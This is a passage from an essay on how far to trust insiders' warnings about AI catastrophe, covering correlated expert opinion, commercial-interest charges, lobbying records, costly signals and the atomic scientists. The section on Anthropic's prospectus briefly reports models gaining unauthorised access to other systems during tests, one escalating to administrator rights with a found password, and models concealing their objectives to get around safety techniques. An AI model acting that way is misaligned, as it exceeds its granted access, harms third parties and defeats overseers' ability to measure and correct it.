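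Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. In the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that teaching these concepts might change minds, but it is just as possible that people who are already worried read more about safety. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme that Field also attended.

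### When a second warning adds nothing

A numerical example illustrates Goldman's point that a mere follower adds no evidence. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, then hears a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 percent. A second, independent warning with the same ratio raises the odds to 9:9, or 50 percent. But if the second expert merely repeats the first and would have done so whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 25 percent.

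Most real cases fall between full independence and full copying. Suppose each expert, judging alone, would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, a ratio of 3. The second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. Once the first has warned, the second will also warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Copying half the time therefore removes most of the second warning's value as evidence, cutting its ratio from 3 to 1.33. After both warnings, the listener should put the probability of danger at about 31 percent.

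*Harvard, M.I.T. Scientists Stress Dangers of Secrecy* (The Harvard Crimson, November 1945) reported that 515 scientists from the two universities had issued a joint plea for international control. Their signatures amount to far fewer than 515 separate pieces of evidence, because the scientists had read the same arguments and signed the same text. The same is true of the thousand or more lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter.

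AI researchers can come to share a belief without deliberately copying anyone. Hinton taught Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Leike and Coxon later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic too. Many people who work on AI safety met through effective altruism and read the same few books before they had seen a frontier model. Hiring adds to the effect, because a company that describes its product as dangerous will tend to attract applicants who agree and put off those who think the idea is silly. If so, most of its staff would believe in the danger whether or not it was real.

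### Anthropic's staff and the American public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and US adults answered largely the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

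*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method. The company polled its own employees and received 1,334 replies. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 members of an online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Depending on the question, between 12 and 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so the two sets of percentages are not perfectly comparable. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44 percent.

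The questions covered ability and the economy, not extinction. The answers still help in judging whether experts agree independently. About 1,200 employees agreed about the Nobel-level discovery, but they share an employer, tools and internal news. Selection could explain their agreement, if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply. Experience could also explain it, because employees see evidence at work that most Americans lack. For example, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

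Two findings by Sacher and colleagues support experience as the explanation. Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now, and in both groups people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, so staff do not seem to reason about the economy in an unusual way. But people who joined because they expected rapid progress could give the same answers, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would survey employees on their first day and again two years later. If new staff start out close to the public and move towards their colleagues as they work with the models, experience probably explains much of the difference, although they could also be picking up their colleagues' opinions.

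Some of the gap may reflect differences between people's jobs rather than disagreement. Programmers at Anthropic and nurses in Ohio could both be right about how much of their own work AI will do by 2030. But everyone asked about a Nobel-level discovery was predicting the same event, and by 2031 it should be clear which group judged it better.

The staff of one lab are also a poor guide to AI experts in general. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that there was a "night and day" gap between a wary public and optimistic experts. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. A person can expect a positive effect and still see a serious risk of extinction, but the result shows that working in AI does not make most people pessimistic.

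### Agreement between rivals

People who take the warnings seriously can reply that the agreement extends well beyond one company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for staff, customers and money, and their leaders often criticise one another in public. Each company also has unpublished results that the others cannot see. When researchers at all three say they are afraid, they are drawing on partly separate evidence, so their agreement counts for more than the same number of warnings from one firm. It counts for less than agreement between strangers, because people often change jobs between these companies. All three also sell AI, so if that creates a commercial motive for alarm, they all share it.

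Yoshua Bengio's agreement is harder to dismiss. He is a professor in Montreal who has never worked for a frontier lab, so a lab's hiring choices or shares in the company can't explain his opinion. He has also written that he did not take the danger seriously until early 2023, after decades of research on neural networks. But he shares a field, many friends and a body of arguments with Hinton, who changed his mind at about the same time.

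LeCun has much the same background. He worked in Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and has known Bengio for decades, yet he reached the opposite conclusion. Since people with this training don't always come to believe in the danger, the agreement between Hinton and Bengio is somewhat more informative. But a listener who counts their warnings must also count his dissent. With the invented figures above, an expert who does not warn has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half. If all three had reached their views independently, the two warnings would raise the listener's estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent, and LeCun's dissent would lower it to 33 percent.

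## Commercial interest and the charge of hype

Most of the insiders who warn about AI, though not Yoshua Bengio, work for companies that sell it, and many critics think this explains the warnings. In May 2026, *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* in The New Republic noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. The article called the essay "a pitch deck too".

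The charge rests on three premises:

1. AI companies gain when people think their products are immensely powerful.
2. Warnings of catastrophe make people think so.
3. People are less reliable about claims they gain from.

If all three are true, a warning from an AI company deserves less belief than the same warning from someone with nothing to sell.

AI companies gain when people believe their products are powerful. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 1,300 percent more than a year earlier. By late September, revenue was running at roughly $71 billion a year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. When Jacob Coxon resigned that month, Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to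 the public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion, about 28 times a year's revenue at the September rate. That price makes sense only if investors expect the business to become far bigger.

It is less clear that warnings of catastrophe help commercially. A warning like Coxon's may attract investors by presenting AI as extremely powerful, but it may also frighten customers and bring regulation by suggesting that AI's makers may be unable to control it. Observers disagreed about which effect would be larger. Axios noted that some people read Evan Hubinger's post supporting Coxon as a terrible communications gaffe, while others read it as deliberate "fear marketing".

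People with a stake in the outcome are less reliable, but as the example of Dunn and the dam showed, that is usually a reason to give their warnings less weight rather than ignore them.

### Criti-hype and four versions of the charge

Critics often call these warnings "criti-hype". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel introduced the word in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology. His main targets were academics and journalists outside the companies. Some took social media firms' boasts about their power to influence users and presented the same power as a threat. He thought these academics and journalists had interests of their own, because alarming claims about a fashionable technology attract research grants and readers.

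Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to Coxon and Hubinger, and defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that companies use to promote their technology. Vinsel accused critics of technology of being too credulous, whereas Jones accuses the people he describes of marketing. Both accusations depend on the claims being exaggerated. That was easier to argue in 2021 than it is now that AI systems have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and broken into companies' networks, although claims about superintelligence are still forecasts.

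Critics who call the warnings hype may have any of four explanations in mind, and each leads us to expect different evidence.

| Version | What the warner really thinks | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The danger is invented or inflated | Companies with the most AI to sell warn the most, and they tone it down where lying is punishable |
| Distraction | Complaints about present harms are the real threat to the company | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms |
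| Burdening rivals | Regulation would hurt competitors more | Companies that warn support specific, costly bills |
| Sincere belief shaped by interest | The danger is real | The fear is genuine, but the warner's conclusions leave the company free to carry on |

### Advertising

In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode describes the news coverage of these warnings as "a lot of free marketing". Cal Newport calls the practice of issuing them "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that a company would stop work at once if it believed its own warnings, and that otherwise it would be frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

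The comparison with Ford also shows that the theory is odd, because companies with dangerous products have usually hidden the danger, as tobacco firms did for decades. A defender of the theory can reply that causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette seem more impressive, whereas an AI that could take over the world sounds capable enough to do ordinary work such as accounting.

If fear of extinction helps sell AI, the executives with the most AI to sell should be spreading it. In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements on the subject. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI might destroy humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Jeff Bezos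 of Amazon had called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, had compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and its value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

The warnings came instead from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lovely's comparison is good evidence that companies do not generally expect to gain from talk of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about start-ups. Microsoft has many other products and mainly needs its customers to feel safe, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade investors to put tens of billions of dollars into something much bigger than a chatbot. The executives who dismissed the danger also had commercial interests. Huang, for example, would have lost a great deal of money if AI had slowed down.

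The timing of the warnings is harder to explain as advertising. In February 2015, ten months before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a private email to Musk that May, later made public through their lawsuit, Altman said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost certainly no, and asked whether his company should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". OpenAI had no commercial product until 2020.

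Altman had something to gain even from this private email, because Musk already feared AI and Altman wanted his support for a project that Musk went on to fund. The blog post is better evidence, because Altman published it before he had a company to promote. Lovely also quotes an employee of a leading lab who had discussed the matter privately with the people concerned and usually found their worry genuine. But the employee is anonymous and worked for one of the companies under suspicion.

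Lovely noticed that Altman and Amodei had sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. In November 2023 Altman said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in October 2024 Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits. If the warnings were advertising, they should have increased as the companies had more to sell. The trend later reversed. Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, and in September he said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Both warnings came shortly before Anthropic raised a great deal of money, but the models had also become much more capable.

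The seventeen-day gap between Amodei's essay and Anthropic's $30 billion funding round is less suspicious than it looks. CNBC reported on 7 January, almost three weeks before the essay, that Anthropic had agreed terms with investors at a valuation of $350 billion. The final valuation of $380 billion was that figure plus the $30 billion raised. Also, a company that raises money several times a year and warns about AI every few weeks will often do the two close together by coincidence.

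The companies' reaction in September does not suggest they were pleased with the publicity. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) describes an industry unsure how to promote AI's benefits amid so many frightening stories, and afraid above all that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Anthropic responded by talking up its safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

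By 10 November, Anthropic was offering its shares at prices that valued it at no more than $1.4 trillion. Nolan attributes the fall from $2 trillion mostly to a slump in AI shares, which followed Democratic gains in the elections and fears of stricter regulation. A scandal at Nvidia and earlier fears about safety, many of which Anthropic had voiced itself, made things worse. Nobody can say how much of the fall the September warnings caused, but they did not stop people from buying. The IPO on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, up from the IPO price of $83.

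### What Anthropic told investors

An executive who exaggerates in an essay or an interview risks little more than embarrassment, but exaggerating in a prospectus carries legal risk. Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement misstates or omits something important. The company can be liable even if its mistake was innocent.

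Days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* offered the AI companies' lawyers a mock risk factor stating that the company could not guarantee its products would not cause the collapse of civilization. Anthropic gave a similar warning in the prospectus it made public on 26 October, stating that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ortutay reports that risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company.

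The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing are less impressive as testimony because the law mostly punishes companies for hiding risks, not for exaggerating them. Shareholders rarely have reason to sue over a predicted disaster that never happened, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. But the same comparison gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that has not warned of human extinction.

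Suppose Anthropic's lawyers would include the sentence about existential risk with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.85 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a reader who initially put the probability of real danger at 10 percent should raise it to about 11 percent. The threat of a lawsuit adds little to the sentence's credibility, because shareholders could not sue after human extinction.

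The prospectus is stronger evidence where it reports facts about the company. According to Mills, it discloses that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and then reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that it had found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The company could be sued if it had invented either statement, so this reassurance deserves as much weight as the disclosure about unauthorised access.

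*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another admission, that the concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", which supports Coxon's claim about what AI developers believe. Anthropic also reports in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. A month earlier, The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, described a draft in which the company also conceded that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

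In a later amendment, Anthropic disclosed that, by its internal estimates, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. That means roughly a doubling of the pace of AI development, driven largely by AI doing the research. Anthropic added that no current model had met that definition. The disclosure would alarm a safety researcher but might encourage an investor to buy, which shows how hard it can be to separate a warning from a boast. Anthropic would be taking a legal risk if it had no such estimates, so Jones's claim that there is no evidence at all of recursive self-improvement is too strong, though the estimates themselves are private.

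Anthropic also used the prospectus to sell itself. In a letter to investors, its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. But the filing contradicts the simplest version of the advertising charge, which is that executives talk of doom in public and admit to investors that it is nonsense. Before the prospectus came out, Gizmodo reported that Anthropic expected to tell investors that public hostility to AI was a threat to the business.

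### Distraction from present harms

Other critics object mainly to the companies' reluctance to discuss present harms. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that the real harms of AI come from people and companies using automated systems now, and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

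DAIR republished the response that May, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Baker's list of harms that the hype hid, including biased algorithms, stolen data and AI's energy use. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the statement, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

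In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

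People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. All the groups were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the marketing professionals at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, similarly found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI.

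This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about one danger leaves people less able to worry about another. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from following months of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi finished their work before the warnings of 2026. The experiments also could not test whether the warnings distract politicians, who have limited time to write laws. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money from the opposing camps had polarised policymakers and undermined their response when the effects on civil rights needed more attention.

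California has legislated on both catastrophic risk and present harms. In autumn 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later a law on the dangers that companion chatbots pose to children. Even if warnings about catastrophe did distract legislators from present harms, and this suited AI companies, the warnings could still be true.

### Rules that burden rivals

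In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described an alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass laws that also benefited the bootleggers.

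The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023. He argued that sincere believers in AI risk were the Baptists, and that executives who hoped for a government-protected cartel were the bootleggers. That October, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of attempting "regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted to shape the rules to suit their own companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a sophisticated capture strategy based on fear. He later blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for turning consumers against AI.

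After Coxon's post, Musk called the alarm a "psy op". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) explains that Musk was agreeing with the researcher Parker Thayer, who saw the alarm as the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer found that people already campaigning about extinction had spread the post in its first minutes. He traced the funding of some of them to Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype developer, who had both invested in Anthropic.

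These critics have interests too. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, Meta was giving away models that strict rules might have restricted, and Musk owns a competitor. A reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his interests has equal reason to discount the critics' accusation.

Thayer's evidence shows that organised campaigners helped Coxon's post spread, but it doesn't show that they wrote the post or that its claims were false. The temporary ban Coxon suggested would also be a strange thing for Anthropic to want just before an IPO. A ban could preserve the current leaders' advantage over newcomers, but it would remove the growth that investors were paying for.

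A company that wants regulation to hold back its rivals has to support some actual regulation. The record on this differs sharply between companies.

OpenAI has mostly called for AI regulation in broad terms while opposing specific rules. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous".

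The clearest test came in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans and could have been sued over catastrophic harm. Start-ups without that much money were largely exempt, so the bill would have applied mainly to the largest companies. OpenAI opposed it in a letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it, according to Pluribus News, while Musk supported it.

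Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The blog Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, but others recorded the company as neutral because it did not endorse the bill. Newsom vetoed it. The following year, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back the milder SB 53, KQED reported. A California State Assembly analysis lists two technology trade groups as opponents of the bill and three more as opposed unless it was amended.

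The companies' election spending is divided the same way. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 elections. Some of the largest groups were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aimed to block state AI rules and punish legislators who proposed them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

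Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, once called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, which *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) describes as a record for the two companies.

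OpenAI opposed the bills that would have imposed burdensome regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win such regulation. Its record better fits the suspicion that talking about danger made the company look responsible and helped it keep regulating itself.

Anthropic's record fits the capture charge. It already published safety policies of the kind that SB 53 requires, so it had to change little to comply, while less careful rivals may have had to change more. Those rivals are mostly other large companies, since the law's main duties apply only to developers of the largest models. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also have supported SB 53, so Anthropic's support does not show whether it is a Baptist or a bootlegger. Yandle's point was that a law can have both kinds of supporter. The bootleggers' profits also do not show that the Baptists are wrong about the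 harm.

### Sincere belief shaped by interest

People can be biased without knowing it. In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, gave pairs of people the same file on a motorcycle accident in which the injured rider was suing for $100,000. One person in each pair played the rider and the other the defendant. Before they negotiated, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, and the experimenters paid a bonus for accurate guesses. Those playing the rider still guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than those playing the defendant. Pairs who learned their roles only after reading the file were much more likely to settle.

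Taking a side was enough to change how people in this experiment read the evidence, even though none of them gained by guessing wrongly. Most AI developers have been on a side for years.

Self-interest could lead AI researchers to understate the danger rather than exaggerate it. A researcher who wants to keep a well-paid job at Anthropic has a motive to believe that the risk is small enough to justify staying. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 60 percent would find it much harder to keep working there than someone who put it at 10 percent, so self-interest could have lowered Hubinger's estimate.

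The bias is more likely to affect what developers think should be done. In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI more safely. Jakub Pachocki also assumed that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier when he defended its work on recursive self-improvement. People at each company have concluded that the world is better off if their company continues. Some of them may be right, but the conclusion is so convenient for them that outsiders should check it carefully.

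The New Republic judges the proposals in Amodei's essay, such as transparency laws, research and progressive taxation, to be reasonable but too modest for someone who believes that civilization may be a year or two from disaster. It takes this as a sign that he doesn't fully believe his own warning. But he could equally be sincerely frightened and considering only remedies that his company could survive.

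Campaigners outside the companies may also be biased in the companies' favor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI safety advocates do not issue warnings in order to help the labs, but that many risk being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them.

This version of the charge fits the evidence best. It can explain why the fears are older than the products, why they appear in a document that investors can sue over, and why the people who hold them keep building. It also damages the warning least. If it is right, listeners should treat the claim that AI is dangerous as honest and direct most of their suspicion at the claim that the speaker's employer must therefore hurry.

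### Who gains, and how much

Talk of what "AI companies" gain also hides large differences between the people who give the warnings.

An AI company gains when people believe its next model will be extraordinary, but loses when they believe it cannot control the models it has. Its credibility can therefore vary by subject. OpenAI or Anthropic is making a statement against its own interest when it admits that a model broke into someone else's computers. Predicting that AI will soon do most of a research laboratory's work, however, also promotes the company's products.

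Executives share the company's financial interest, and their stakes are large enough to matter. If an executive owns 1 percent of a company worth $1.4 trillion, a warning that raises the share price by 0.1 percent makes that person $14 million richer, while one that leads to strict regulation and cuts the price by 10 percent costs them $1.4 billion. An executive thinking only of money should therefore warn about AI if the warning will impress investors and keep quiet if it might influence Congress, as such warnings clearly were doing by September 2026.

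Ordinary employees may also be rich. The New Republic reports that more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff recently sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. Anthropic's staff could sell a tenth of their shares on the day of the IPO, according to Dina. But if a warning raised the share price by a tenth of a percent, someone with $11 million of shares would gain only $11,000. That employee would risk a career by embarrassing the company, while the other shareholders would benefit without taking that risk. Money is therefore a poor explanation of why Hubinger or Samuel Marks spoke.

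The desire for colleagues' respect may be a better reason to doubt a warning than commercial interest. At a company where senior people tend to be the most worried, an employee may gain it by expressing alarm. A listener who suspects this should pay particular attention to employees who voice fears that are unpopular in their own company. Marks also spoke against his employer's interest when he named commercial pressure as one reason companies push ahead. City AM reported the remark while Anthropic was preparing its IPO.

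People without shares have the least to gain from the companies' success, which is one reason Bengio's opinion carries weight. Coxon, who still holds OpenAI shares, does not quite belong in this group. Some people in the group have other interests. Wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An organisation that depends on those donors will find it hard to announce that the danger has passed.

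Alarming claims also attract an audience. The Inquirer describes a YouTube presenter whose video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then drew 10 million views. Sceptics sell books and subscriptions too. Bender, for example, co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025). As in Vinsel's essay, people who own no shares in a technology can still have an interest in how it is discussed.

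### Were the atomic scientists disinterested?

The New Republic contrasts AI executives with the makers of the atomic bomb. None of the scientists held shares in the bomb, and their warnings did not raise its value to any investor. Financially, they were much closer to Yoshua Bengio, an academic, than to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

The atomic scientists stood to gain considerable influence from their warnings. Before the war, few politicians had reason to consult a nuclear physicist. By the winter of 1945, senators were asking physicists for advice, and the more frightening the bomb seemed, the more people wanted to hear from those who understood it. The scientists used this fear deliberately. In a magazine article of January 1946, the chemist Harold Urey told readers, "I write this to frighten you," which critics would have called fear marketing if he had been selling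 something.

The atomic scientists also had a stake in who controlled their field. The May–Johnson bill, the first postwar bill to regulate atomic energy, would have continued strict secrecy and exposed scientists who broke it to long prison sentences. The scientists fought for civilian control. They had public reasons for this, but they were also defending their freedom to publish, teach and choose their own research. They hated working in secret, so they had a personal interest in arguing that secrecy could not protect the American monopoly on the bomb.

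The atomic scientists' claim that other countries could soon build a bomb served their interests, but it was true. The evidence for it was widely known nuclear physics, which did not depend on what the scientists wanted. A listener who discounted the claim because of those interests, as critics now ask people to do with warnings about AI, would have been wrong on the main point.

Research money gave the atomic scientists a different incentive. The armed forces began funding university science soon after the war, often basic research with no obvious military use. In October 1946 the physicist Philip Morrison, who had helped assemble the Nagasaki bomb, told a public forum that the military had supported half the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society. He said some universities got 90 percent of their research money from the Navy. By 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic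 Energy Commission provided about 96 percent of federal spending on university research in the physical sciences.

Fear of the bomb, including a Soviet one, helped justify military spending on physics. In that sense the scientists' warnings were good for physics, much as warnings about AI may be good for AI companies. But the scientists asked for international control and an end to the arms race. If they had succeeded, the military would have had much less reason to pay for their laboratories, so few of them can have been campaigning for the money.

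The funding gave them more reason to stop campaigning. Morrison predicted that the contracts would gradually come to require weapons work, and that physicists would see the danger but accept the money anyway because they needed machines no university could afford. By the spring of 1947 the campaign was on the defensive, and many of the scientists had returned to military research. General Groves joked that after six months of freedom "their feet began to itch". Most of them had less choice than he implied, since refusing military money could mean giving up nuclear physics.

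## Warnings that cost the warner money, work or position

A physicist who turned down military money in 1947 would have given people good reason to believe he meant what he said about the bomb. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It shows sincerity because an insincere person would be unwilling to take the loss.

Michael Spence explained the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a paper about employers who cannot tell which applicants are able. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1, and the less able worker needs twice as much effort to get the same education. Employers pay 2 to everyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of reaching that level is equivalent to losing 1.5 in pay for a less able worker, the extra pay of 1 is not worth it. For an able worker, the effort is equivalent to losing only 0.75,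 so only able workers get the education. Employers can then identify able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to 0.75 for everyone, everyone would get the education, and employers could not use it to tell workers apart.

Giving up a job or shares costs a liar as much as an honest person, but the honest person gets more in return. Suppose an engineer can expect attention worth $300,000 from resigning publicly. Someone who wants only the attention would give up no more than that. Someone who also thinks the work could kill people might value getting out and raising the alarm at another $700,000, and so would give up as much as $1 million. If resigning costs $500,000, only the believer resigns. If it costs $100,000, both resign, and observers can't tell from the resignation which of them is sincere. If it costs $2 million, neither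 resigns, so a very high cost also stops sincere people from giving a warning this way.

A sacrifice is evidence that the speaker believes the warning, not that the warning is true. Suppose the resident below the dam hears a warning from an engineer who is equally likely to be honest or to want attention. An honest engineer would warn with probability 0.8 if the dam were unsafe and 0.2 if it were sound, and an attention-seeker would warn either way. A warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the dam is unsafe (0.9) as if it is sound (0.6), which raises the resident's estimate that the dam is unsafe from 10 percent to 14 percent. If the engineer then gives up more than any attention-seeker would, the resident can conclude that the engineer is honest, so the ratio rises to 4 and the estimate to 31 percent. A larger sacrifice would not raise the estimate further. The same limit applied to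 Pell when he was sincere but often mistaken.

Sincere people have made large sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they were sure that Christ would return on 22 October. A sacrifice can still be indirect evidence that a belief is true, because a person who is about to give up their savings has a strong reason to check first. Afterwards they may be less willing to question the belief, because it is hard to admit having given up so much for a mistake.

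### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in December 1944, more than seven months before Hiroshima. Holdren's obituary in *Science*, *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would not succeed.

Rotblat, a Pole working with the British team, had joined the bomb project because he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account* (1985), he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of an arms race between East and West. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

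The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded by producing a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe for a private, charitable purpose. He had permission from James Chadwick, head of the British team, but the visits still broke a security rule. The agents had also invented conversations and given dates for them that he could easily disprove.

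The intelligence chief admitted that the dossier was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

Rotblat lost his place in the project, his papers and, for a time, his good name when he left. But his departure could not work as a signal, because the people who might have learned from it did not know his reason. By 1985 he was a well-known peace campaigner and lost nothing by explaining why he had left. Readers have to take his word for his motives, although the fact that he left when almost everyone else stayed supports his account.

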